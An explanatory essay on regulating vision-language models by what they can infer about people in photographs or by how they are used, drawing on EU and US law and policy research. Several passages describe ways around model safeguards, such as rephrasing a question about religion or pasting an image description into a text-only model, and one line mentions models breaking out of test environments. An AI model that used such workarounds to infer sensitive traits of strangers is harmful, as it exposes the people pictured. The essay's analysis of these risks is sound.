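# Should general vision-language models be regulated by what they can infer or by how they are used?

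## One model, one photograph and several kinds of law

A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence model that takes images and text as input and responds in text. The current chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all work this way. The same model can transcribe a receipt, explain a chart or describe a painting, so it can be called a "general model" for short.

Users also send these models photographs of people. A general model can guess a stranger's age, origin, religion, politics or sexual orientation from a picture of their face or living room, even though its developer never built it as a biometric system (software that measures bodies to recognise or sort people). Several of these are sensitive traits, a category that also includes race and health and that the law protects more strongly than other facts.

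Legislators wrote the best-known laws on face data with dedicated biometric systems in mind. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, and in 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which bans some sorting of people by biometric data. The spread of general models also raises the question of whether to regulate what a model can infer about a person or how people use the model.

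### From pixels to an answer

Most general vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*BtsPruner*, 2026). Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) summarizes their work as encoding, reasoning and decoding.

Software first cuts a photograph into small squares, or patches. Each patch becomes a token, the unit in which a language model handles its input (in text, a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, so a photograph 1,000 pixels square needs 36 patches across and 36 down, or 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's current models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph 1,024 pixels square makes 1,024 patches, which OpenAI bills as 1,229 tokens on GPT-6 Astra.

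The image encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so the numbers for a patch of cheek also carry some information about the rest of the face and the room behind it. The projector converts the lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes patches and words as one sequence, with 1,296 tokens from the photograph and perhaps a dozen from the question.

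The language model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. If $v$ stands for the tokens of the image and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for those of the text, the probability of the whole text is

$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v).$$

The model generates "She looks about thirty" piece by piece in this loop. Nobody built a separate component for guessing age or religion. The model uses the same parameters (the numbers set during training) to suggest a recipe from a picture of a fridge and to guess someone's religion.

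That is a break with earlier software. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) explains that before general models, a developer who wanted a program to recognise sex or age from pictures had to train it on photographs labelled for that task, and the program could do only that. With a general model, the user types a sentence describing the task.

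*From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes "native" models, including early ones such as Fuyu and EVE, which feed image patches straight into the language model without a separate image encoder. A rule that regulated image encoders would not cover them.

### What a face recognition system does instead

A face recognition system also turns pixels into lists of numbers, but it uses them to compare faces. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US scientific academies, splits the process into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in the image and often rotates, centres and resizes it. The resulting image is commonly 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores. The feature extractor turns this image into a face template, a numerical record that lets software recognise the same face again. The comparator takes two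 templates and returns a similarity score, often between 0 and 1.

Training pushes the feature extractor to ignore lighting, expression, head angle and ageing, and to keep what distinguishes one person from another. The operator stores the resulting templates, and the system compares each new face with them, as the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes in *Facial recognition*. This works extremely well with standardised photographs. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the correct entry in 99.9 percent of searches through mugshots of 12 million people. The National Academies also warn that a template can reveal other facts, such as a person's sex, and that an attacker can, with some effort, turn it back into an image somewhat like the original face.

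A general model computes numbers that describe the whole picture and uses them for one answer. It has no database of earlier faces to compare them with. Claude can refer back to images from earlier in the same conversation, according to Anthropic's guide, but a user who wants two faces compared has to supply both. Still, a general model does compute numbers from the pixels of a face, and BIPA protects a "scan of hand or face geometry", so the resemblance to face recognition is legally relevant.

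General models have also been much worse than dedicated networks at matching faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, showed 27 openly available models pairs of photographs and asked, "Are these two images of the same person?" Each set of 6,000 pairs was half matches and half mismatches, so random guessing would score 50 percent on average. Nine models scored within half a point of that. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, averaged 81.1 percent over six sets, against 97.3 percent for a dedicated network. The researchers add that such models can describe a person's appearance and basic traits such as age and gender, but fail on the finer detail needed to identify them.

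Licence terms kept commercial models out of that test, and the open models it covered are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. But *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2026) found that general models still did worse than dedicated systems when the two pictures came from different types of sensor.

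A general model can nonetheless name the person in a photograph. In 2023, according to the trade news site Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, an OpenAI policy researcher said that GPT-4 could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but did not match faces to pictures on the internet as the face-search companies Clearview AI and PimEyes do. The model probably learned these names in training, when it processed many captioned pictures of famous people. A model can also name someone who isn't famous if the photograph shows a name badge or an email address.

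### Identification, categorisation and inference

People often confuse three terms that recur in the law and the research. The AI Act defines two of them, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions.

Biometric identification means establishing who a person is by comparing body measurements with stored ones. In an example from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, cameras film an incident at a stadium, and the system then compares the faces on the footage with a database to find the offenders. (Checking one face against one record, as a phone does when it unlocks, has its own name, biometric verification.)

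Biometric categorisation means using body data to assign a person to a group, without needing to identify them. The Commission's page gives the example of a camera on a tobacco vending machine that places the buyer in an age group. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 16* page, lists possible categories, from hair colour and tattoos to religion and sexual or political orientation. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates the ban on certain sensitive categories in *Prohibited practices* with a hypothetical social media platform that uses biometric data from people's photographs to sort them by presumed sexual orientation and chooses their advertisements on that basis.

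Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for working out a trait of a person that the data do not state. The practice is older than general models. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) cites a study in which a recommender system inferred users' gender from their film ratings alone. A model can also infer traits from a photograph that does not show the person. Tömekçe and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, a photograph of a student's room. The model picked out the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on the wall and inferred that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin. In a photograph of a kitchen, it marked a document that was too small to read. An enlargement showed a Colorado tax form, which identified the location.

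Categorisation and inference overlap. Guessing someone's religion from the shape of their face is both, but guessing it from a crucifix on the wall is only inference, because a crucifix is not data about the person's body. A guess based on a headscarf is harder to classify. Since a general model processes all parts of the image together, its answer alone does not show which part led to the guess.

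*Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) draws on data protection law to rank privacy risks in images. It puts faces at the top, as biometric data, and race, religion and political beliefs lower down, as "personal metadata". Yet a user of a general model can get from a face to a guess at religion with one question. If *MultiPriv* (2025) is right, perceiving the face is also the smaller part of the problem. It tested more than 50 models on 36 privacy-related attributes and identified reasoning, the linking of one clue with another, as the main driver of privacy risk.

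### Five requests

Five requests to the same general model make these distinctions concrete. The first four concern one photograph of one person.

- Request A: a blind user asks what the person looks like.
- Request B: a shop asks whether a customer looks over 18.
- Request C: a private user asks whether the person is gay.
- Request D: a user asks for the person's name.
- Request E: a campaign firm sorts 100,000 profile photographs by presumed politics in order to target messages.

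In the standard three-part design, the image encoder produces the same 1,296 tokens for A, B, C and D, and only the dozen words after them change. Someone who could observe only the encoder could not tell the blind user from the person who wants to out a colleague.

Request E differs from the others mainly in the number of photographs, and processing many photographs costs little. According to Anthropic's guide, a thousand photographs of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels cost about 1.30 dollars on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The campaign firm would pay about 130 dollars for its 100,000, plus a little for the text of the questions and answers. If the pictures were thumbnails of 200 by 200 pixels, at 64 tokens each, the images alone would cost between six and seven dollars. On GPT-6 Astra, which costs ten dollars per million input tokens in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, the full-size photographs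 would cost roughly 1,200 dollars. Tömekçe and colleagues, using 2024 models, already found machine inference 480 times faster and about 117 times cheaper than human labelling. A determined stranger could always study one person's kitchen, but hardly anyone could afford to study everybody's, and Tömekçe and colleagues argue that many people's privacy had rested on that expense.

The accuracy of the guesses varies a good deal with the trait and with what the picture shows, but the campaign firm gets its 100,000 labels whether or not they are right.

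### Where a law can take hold

A law can apply at four points between the photograph and any harm to the person in it: the collection of face data, the model's capability, the act of inference, and the use of the result.

Collection means taking, uploading or storing a picture of a face, or computing a template from it. Much existing law regulates this step, including BIPA, which governs the collection and storage of what it calls "biometric identifiers". Such rules have already affected general models. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI held back ChatGPT's face analysis in 2023, partly because some jurisdictions require consent for the use of biometric data. But collection does little to distinguish requests A, B, C and D, because all four begin with the same upload.

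A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. A rule on capabilities would apply before anyone used the model on a particular person's photograph. A regulator might test the model on a few thousand labelled pictures and restrict its sale if it predicted sexual orientation too accurately.

The act of inference is the moment when a model produces a guess about a particular person. A rule here would bar an answer to request C even if the user did nothing with it. Request D shows how inference differs from capability. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude refuses to name people in images. This refusal is a safeguard, a measure that stops a model from answering some requests. It works at the moment of the answer, and the model may well still have the ability to produce the name.

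Use is what someone does with the model or its output, such as the shop turning the customer away, the campaign firm sending its messages, or the private user telling the family. A rule that covered only use would not apply to request C until someone took an action like these.

Regulation can thus target a general model's capability, the act of inference or the model's use. Choosing among these also means choosing who carries the duty, and the AI Act defines the relevant terms. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market. A deployer uses it under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, as shown in its instructions and marketing. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from human behaviour one could reasonably expect.

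Supporters of regulating inference think the law should limit which traits a general model is able or allowed to guess about a person, regardless of who asks or why. Supporters of regulating use would leave the model's abilities alone and penalise the people and firms who use them to do harm. An intermediate position is that the provider should be held responsible for harmful uses of its model that it could have foreseen and did too little to prevent.

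## The case for regulating what models can infer

Suppose a man makes request C, asking a general model whether a colleague is gay, and keeps the answer to himself. No rule on use applies, but he now knows, or thinks he knows, something his colleague had kept private. Supporters of regulating inference start from this case, arguing that the colleague has already been harmed and that anything the man does next can only add to the harm.

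### Why act before anyone misuses the answer

Supporters of regulating inference argue that exposure happens when the model makes the guess. Nobody can undo that exposure, so a penalty for spreading the secret comes too late for the person concerned. EU law already partly reflects this view. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the Act's prohibitions from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the EU's data protection authorities hold that a guess about a sensitive trait can itself be sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice likewise counts processing that can reveal such a trait as processing of sensitive data.

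People cannot reliably protect their privacy by choosing their pictures carefully, because details that reveal little separately can reveal private facts in combination. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that shows a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and an unusual treatment device. No single detail identifies the patient, but together they can reveal an illness and a hospital, and narrow the candidates to a few people. The paper also cites an older finding that postal code, date of birth and gender together single out 87 percent of the US population. If exposure comes from combining details, a law that protects only the obviously private ones, such as faces and passports, will miss much of it.

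General models also let anyone combine information this way cheaply. A regulator that once had to monitor a few specialist vendors would now have to monitor everyone with an account.

Most of what users do with a model's answers is hidden. An employer who rejects an applicant after asking a model about her religion won't tell her, so she can't complain. Private users are even harder to reach because the AI Act does not count them as deployers. Developers are few and easy to find. Supporters therefore conclude that the law should make developers limit what their models can infer, or at least what the models tell users.

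Much of the case for regulating what models can infer depends on factual claims that could turn out to be wrong. Models' guesses have to be accurate enough to expose people. Harmful uses have to go undetected so often that punishing the ones that come to light deters few people. Developers have to be able to limit this ability without ruining the model, and the limits have to remain useful even though anyone can download and run open-weight models. Existing law has to leave a gap that a new rule would fill.

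Supporters sometimes argue that inference does harm whether or not it is accurate, since a correct guess exposes a person and a wrong one labels them falsely. But a wrong guess does little damage unless someone acts on it, for example by firing or beating the person, so this version of the argument lends support to regulating use.

### Stark and Hutson on reading character from bodies

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) give a more radical reason for disregarding accuracy. They think that inferring a person's character from the body is illegitimate in itself. Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's inner qualities by their outward appearance. The Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the eighteenth century, and its best-known branch, phrenology, judged those qualities by the shape of the skull. Stark and Hutson define physiognomic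 AI as the use of software to infer or rank a person's body composition, protected class status (a US legal term covering traits such as race, sex and religion), character, abilities or future prospects from physical or behavioural characteristics.

They object that such inferences don't work and would be unjust even if they did. They reject the suggestion that better data might fix the technology: "All the data in the world cannot salvage conceptual and moral bankruptcy." Collecting that data would also require much more surveillance.

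The claim that inferring traits from appearance can't work is much stronger for some items in Stark and Hutson's definition than for others. They are most persuasive about predicting who will commit a crime or be a good employee, since nobody has good grounds for thinking that a face shows either. But their definition also includes protected class status, and people can usually guess a stranger's sex correctly from a photograph. For traits like that, the argument has to rest on the moral objection alone.

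Stark and Hutson reject the usual compromises on moral grounds. Notice, consent, opt-outs and human review all accept the practice and change only how it is carried out. They ask readers to imagine phrenologists measuring skulls across public life, and a reform that merely gives each one a supervisor. They want legislators to declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive in itself. Otherwise, they argue, the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and state attorneys general would have to fight every instance separately, and developers would gain power by disputing the evidence each time. They also propose adding physiognomic AI to the practices that BIPA forbids, and banning it in places open to the public such as hotels, restaurants and theatres.

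They cite as a precedent a 2020 bill from the Washington State House of Representatives. The bill targeted software that analyses someone's characteristics to infer their state of mind, character, political affiliation, religious beliefs, immigration status or employability, among other things. But its prohibitions mostly concerned where and why people use such software. They applied to equipment in public places and to decisions with serious consequences, such as those on loans, housing and jobs.

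Stark and Hutson were writing about products. In 2022 a legislator could identify hiring software that scored applicants' faces and ban it. A general model that guesses someone's religion on request also reads receipts, so banning physiognomic AI in that model means banning a kind of answer rather than the whole product.

### A ban whatever the purpose

European regulators reached a similar position through data protection. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that restricted police use of real-time face identification in public places, with many exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in June with their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They called for a general ban on any use of AI to recognise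 human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices and the way people type.

The Commission's draft regulated remote identification according to who used it and why. The two bodies objected that "the intrusiveness of the processing does not necessarily depend on its purpose." A private security firm that scans a station threatens the same rights as the police do. The system has to process every passenger to find a handful of suspects, and nobody had worked out how to inform them all properly. The heads of the two bodies said that remote identification would mean "the end of anonymity in those places", according to the trade publication Computer Weekly.

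That remark and most of the reasoning behind the general ban concern biometric identification. A separate demand is more relevant to general models. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to forbid public authorities and private companies from using AI to sort people by biometric data into groups based on ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which EU law prohibits discrimination. This proposed ban did not mention the purpose of the sorting. They also wanted to prohibit inferring people's emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

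They also distrusted lists of dangerous uses, and pointed out that the Commission's closed list of "high-risk" applications already left out setting insurance premiums and assessing medical treatments. But they also gave a reason to regulate by use when they wrote that a provider cannot always assess every use of its system, so the user should carry out a more detailed assessment that takes account of the context.

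Legislators adopted only part of this. The final Act bans using biometric data to infer certain sensitive traits of individuals, but gender is not among them. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the ban depends on the system's objective and design, so purpose still matters, although the EDPB and EDPS had tried to remove it.

### Misuse prevented and good use lost

Neither Stark and Hutson nor the two European bodies say much about the downsides of a ban. Those downsides are the main difficulty with dual-use technology, which has both good and harmful uses. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) offer a way to weigh them. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and they divide it into stages: someone acquires the capability, they misuse it, the misuse does harm, and society responds. A government can intervene at any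 stage by limiting the capability, reducing the harm or punishing the culprit.

Nearly every measure against misuse also blocks some good use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{value per use}}}_{\text{value ratio}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of misuses caught}}{\%\text{ of uses caught}} \times \frac{\text{effect on misuses}}{\text{effect on uses}}}_{\text{targetedness ratio}}$$

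Their prose inverts the targetedness ratio at one point, but the formula is the version that fits their argument. The expression multiplies out to the harm a measure prevents divided by the good it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the measure.

Suppose that of 1,000 requests about photographs of people, 10 are misuses, and that each misuse does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio, which is the total harm from misuse divided by the total good from ordinary use, is 10/990 × 20, or about 0.2. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses a measure blocks divided by the share of ordinary requests it blocks. A measure is worth having if the product of the two ratios is greater than 1. If a developer removed the model's ability to comment on people at all, every misuse would stop and so would every good use. The targetedness ratio would be 1 and the product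 0.2, so the good lost would be about five times the harm prevented. A filter that blocked 80 percent of the misuses and 5 percent of the ordinary requests would have a targetedness ratio of 16 and a product of about 3.2. It would still be worth having until it blocked roughly 16 percent of the ordinary requests.

The answer depends heavily on which inference the law restricts. Few people have a good reason to ask a model for a stranger's sexual orientation, so a filter on that question would block few legitimate requests. Many people have a good reason to ask about age, such as shopkeepers who must not sell alcohol to children.

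Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures at the later stages, because those who act later know more about what the culprit did. They call capability restrictions "a blunt tool" but name circumstances in which such restrictions are more likely to be justified.

One condition for restricting what models can infer is that measures at other stages don't work well enough. Inference from faces meets this condition fairly well. When propaganda spreads on a social network, the platform can label it or show it to fewer people, but there is no comparable remedy once someone has learned a fact about a colleague. Punishment remains possible, particularly for companies, which keep records and have something to lose, but it is much less clear how often it would reach private individuals.

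Anderljung and Hazell also see a stronger case for restricting a capability when its harm is large, either compared with its benefits or in absolute terms. They cite DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people, as a tool that does more harm than good. "There are certain capabilities that we simply should prefer not to exist," they write. A program built only to detect gay people would belong in the same class, but a general model would not, since most of what it does is useful. A general model could still do grave harm in absolute terms. Anderljung and Hazell mention the use of visual recognition to identify and persecute minorities, particularly the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But a state with its own engineers and cameras does not need a commercial chatbot, so a rule on general models would mainly protect people against employers, relatives and strangers.

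They also ask whether a restriction can leave good uses nearly untouched. When the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can filter requests and answers and look for patterns across them. Request E, which repeats one question for 100,000 photographs, should stand out. A single question is harder to screen. Anderljung and Hazell describe how an early image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, while a request for a horse lying in red liquid could get violent content past a filter. Similarly, a user who wants to know someone's religion could ask which holidays the person probably celebrates.

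By these tests, the case is good for a few narrow limits on the most dangerous and least useful inferences, but poor for a general limit on inferences about people.

### Toxins, phishing and faces

Supporters often point out that governments already restrict dangerous abilities, especially those connected with weapons. Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity, and set it to reward toxicity instead. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

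The comparison helps the supporters in one respect. A list of toxins kills nobody until someone makes the substance, and governments can intervene before then by controlling the chemicals and asking synthesis companies to screen their orders. Once a model has inferred something from a photograph, the user has everything he wanted, so there is no later step at which to stop him.

In most other respects, the comparison with chemical weapons weakens the case for regulating inference. A chemical attack can kill thousands of people, while a guess about one photograph usually harms one person. A developer can also withhold molecules above a toxicity threshold and approve access for the few scientists who need them. No such threshold separates harmful remarks about a person from harmless ones, and millions of people have good reasons to ask about photographs.

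Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a chosen victim while posing as someone they trust, is a closer comparison. A fraudulent message looks much like an ordinary marketing email, and Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a developer could stop a model from writing one without spoiling legitimate uses. They propose instead that developers run advanced models on their own servers, log suspicious requests, and investigate or restrict users who keep making them. A direct question about someone's sexual orientation is easier to recognise than a phishing email, but most other inferences about people are not. For those, logging and follow-up would probably be the more sensible measure too.

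### Capability in current law and bills

Some existing law regulates models by what they can do, before anyone misuses them. The AI Act defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. The EU's code of practice names four that they must always consider: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, which supporters of regulating inference could cite, but the code's four risks are very different from the risk of someone asking a model about a colleague.

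Bills in the US Congress go further. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and assess catastrophic risks. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the same month, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down.

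*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that existed by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits are about as direct as capability regulation can get. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

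These proposals would create much of what a law on inference would need, including testers with access to models before release. In principle, Congress could add inference of sensitive traits to the tests, but the proposals' sponsors are concerned with other dangers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs speaks of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and of models that broke out of test environments.

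These rules would also cover the wrong models. They target the largest and newest, but much smaller models can guess at people's traits. Tsaprazlis and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to judge how much a photograph reveals, and it came close to the leading models. A threshold based on training computation would not cover such a model.

### Describing people without guessing about them

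Another objection is conceptual, so better enforcement would not remove it. Describing a person nearly always involves sorting them into categories. If the blind user of request A sends a photograph and the model replies that an elderly nun is standing outside a church, it has conveyed the person's age, sex and religion. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to ban sorting people by gender from biometric data. Read strictly, their proposal would cover a model that writes "she" after processing an image of a face. Banning the ability to describe people in such terms would come close to banning models from describing people at all.

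Stark and Hutson admit that their definition of physiognomic AI groups seemingly benign technologies with harmful ones, but answer that many common technologies do rely on physiognomic assumptions. They also reject the argument that such systems might help disabled people, comparing it to the phrenologists' good intentions. Their position is consistent, but it leaves blind users with worse descriptions than a sighted friend would give.

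A better reply separates what a picture shows from what someone concludes from it. The model may say that a woman is wearing a headscarf but not that she is Muslim, and it may mention a rainbow badge but must not guess at the wearer's sexual orientation. The blind user then learns what a sighted person would see and can decide whether to draw conclusions. Legislators can write this kind of distinction into law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the AI Act permits sorting people by eye or skin colour but forbids systems that infer their race.

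The reply is a partial concession. A model that can describe a headscarf and was trained on an encyclopaedia can still guess the wearer's religion, and no developer could remove that ability without also removing what the model needs to explain a painting. The distinction therefore works as a rule about the model's answers, so it limits the act of inference. Supporters who want to restrict the capability itself have no equally good reply.

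A limit on inference has unclear boundaries even if it applies only to a model's answers. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked people whether each of 22 attributes could be inferred from 65 photographs, participants agreed more than 90 percent of the time on plain matters such as medical or financial information. Agreement fell to between 55 and 68 percent on race or ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. A regulator would have to decide what a picture shows in the cases where ordinary viewers disagree. A user can also get around the limit by asking the model for a careful description that mentions details such as a headscarf or badge but draws no conclusions, then pasting it into a text-only model and asking the forbidden question there.

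## The case for regulating how models are used

Supporters of regulating use expect people to get around most limits on inference, for example by pasting a description of the image into a text-only model. They would let models answer, and would punish a landlord, employer or stalker who uses the answer to do harm. They argue that the same answer can help one person and harm another, depending on facts the model does not have. They also argue that almost any data can reveal a sensitive trait, so a rule against inference has no natural limit, and that the law already forbids much of the harmful conduct.

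### The same guess at a bank

Suppose a bank asks a model to guess the ethnicity of everyone who applies for a mortgage. It could use the guesses to turn people down, or to check whether its lending software turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group. The bank can't do that check without some idea of who belongs to which group. *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) gives such checks as a reason to regulate sensitive uses of data rather than sensitive categories. The paper is from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank inside the corporate law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

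Its other examples include self-driving cars, which are safer if they can tell a person in a wheelchair from a person sitting down, and software that describes pictures to blind users. A law against inferring disability from images would hinder the car as well as an employer who screens out disabled applicants. A law on use can allow the car to make the inference and still ban the employer's screening.

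This reasoning is convincing for ethnicity, disability and age, but much weaker for request C, in which a user asks whether someone is gay. CIPL's table of ten beneficial uses covers health, ethnicity, religion and political opinion, but not sexual orientation. It includes religion and politics only because moderators have to recognise hate speech, which they can do without guessing the beliefs of a person in a photograph.

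### Facts outside the request

Much of the argument about context comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it. For example, a student's request for an essay looks the same whether the student is cheating on homework or just curious.

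People with bad intentions can also choose what to show the model. A fraudster who asks for a phishing email has no reason to include the harmful page that it will link to. A developer therefore can't block all such misuse without also blocking ordinary requests. Narayanan and Kapoor compare preventing all misuse to building a computer that can't be used for bad things. They would put most defences where the output could cause harm, such as in email scanners.

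That reasoning was about text, but it also applies to photographs. A landlord who wants to avoid Muslim tenants can leave out the tenancy application and send the same picture and question as a caterer who wonders whether to offer halal food. Sometimes, though, the model has plenty of context. In a firm's hiring software, for example, it processes the applications, the job description and the instruction to rank the candidates.

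Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse some requests, such as those for sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

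The same reasoning favours refusing request C. The model can't tell why the man is asking about his colleague, but hardly anyone loses much if it declines to guess strangers' sexual orientation. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people deploy it.

### Almost any data will do

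Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls the extra protection that privacy laws give to sensitive traits a dead end. Many of these laws also protect data from which someone could infer such a trait. Machine learning can infer these traits from most ordinary data, so nearly all personal data arguably becomes sensitive. On that reading, Solove argues, most organisations are already processing a vast amount of data unlawfully.

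In a photograph, the food in a fridge, a calendar on a kitchen wall or a surname on a letterbox can suggest a person's religion. A law that protected every photograph from which a model could infer religion would cover a large share of all photographs.

Solove also considers the choice of sensitive traits arbitrary. The usual list includes trade union membership but not income. Yet a landlord who infers from a photo of an applicant's kitchen that she is poor may harm her more than one who infers that she belongs to a union. Some places already do without fixed categories. According to CIPL, Canada's privacy law lets sensitivity depend on context, and Singapore and Hong Kong have no formal list.

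Solove would make legal protection proportionate to harm and risk, including those that arise from collecting and transferring data as well as using it. His argument therefore only partly supports regulating use alone. If an employer has a model guess the health of all its staff and files the results, it creates a risk before any manager opens the file, and on Solove's principle the law could intervene at that point.

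His criticism is strongest against laws that define which data deserve protection. A rule that stops a model from answering "Is he gay?" doesn't need such a definition, because it applies to what the model writes. Users could still get around the rule, but it would not cover every photograph of a fridge.

### Laws that already cover the conduct

An employer who rejects an applicant because of her religion generally breaks US discrimination law, whether he learned her religion from a model or from another person. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that in most cases existing laws prohibit harmful conduct however people carry it out, with no exception for AI. Someone who attacks another person with a hammer is legally responsible for the attack, and no special legal regime governs how manufacturers make hammers. Legislators likewise did not regulate the protocols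 behind websites and email, but held people responsible for breaking the law with them. Perault proposes spending public money to train prosecutors to build cases that involve AI.

Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. His main complaint is that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with rules on model development, while start-ups can't. The firm stands to gain if the companies it funds avoid those costs. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) later repeated the call to regulate use, and a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* added that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete.

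The firm's interest doesn't refute Perault's argument, but the argument is about a different kind of law. He objects to laws that classify models by the mathematics used to create them and then impose paperwork on the developers. A ban on a few kinds of answer would not depend on how anyone trained the model. Not all critics of model-level rules share his view of developers, either. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should, morally speaking, bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones.

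Existing law also leaves gaps. If the man who made request C tells his colleague's family, he hasn't defrauded anyone or denied anyone a job, and a single conversation is not stalking. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, presents Alicia Solow-Niederman's argument that privacy law is poorly equipped for inference by machine learning. Privacy laws focus on telling users what a company does with their data and letting them choose, and they contain very little about harmful inferences. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* goes further and calls for governing models' ability to infer.

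Supporters of regulating use can answer that these gaps call for new laws on conduct, such as an offence of exposing someone's sexual orientation without consent. Perault himself accepts new laws if they address risks backed by evidence and their benefits exceed their costs. But supporters who give this answer can no longer claim that existing law is enough.

### A duty to justify the guess

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a middle course between banning inferences and penalising harmful use. They start from a weakness in EU data protection law, which gives people some control over the data organisations collect about them but very little over the conclusions organisations draw. They write that inferences are effectively "economy class" personal data.

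They would create a new right against "high-risk inferences". An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it in an important decision, such as one on a loan or a job. Before drawing such an inference, the data controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) would have to justify three things:

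1. why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the chosen purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Afterwards, the person could challenge an unreasonable inference.

If the shop's guess in request B about whether a customer looks over 18 counted as high-risk, the shop would mainly need to show how often its guesses are wrong. A face is a reasonable basis for guessing age, and age matters for selling alcohol. The campaign firm in request E would have a much harder time, because it would have to explain why people's faces are an acceptable basis for guessing their politics, why it may target messages using those guesses, and how accurate its 100,000 labels are.

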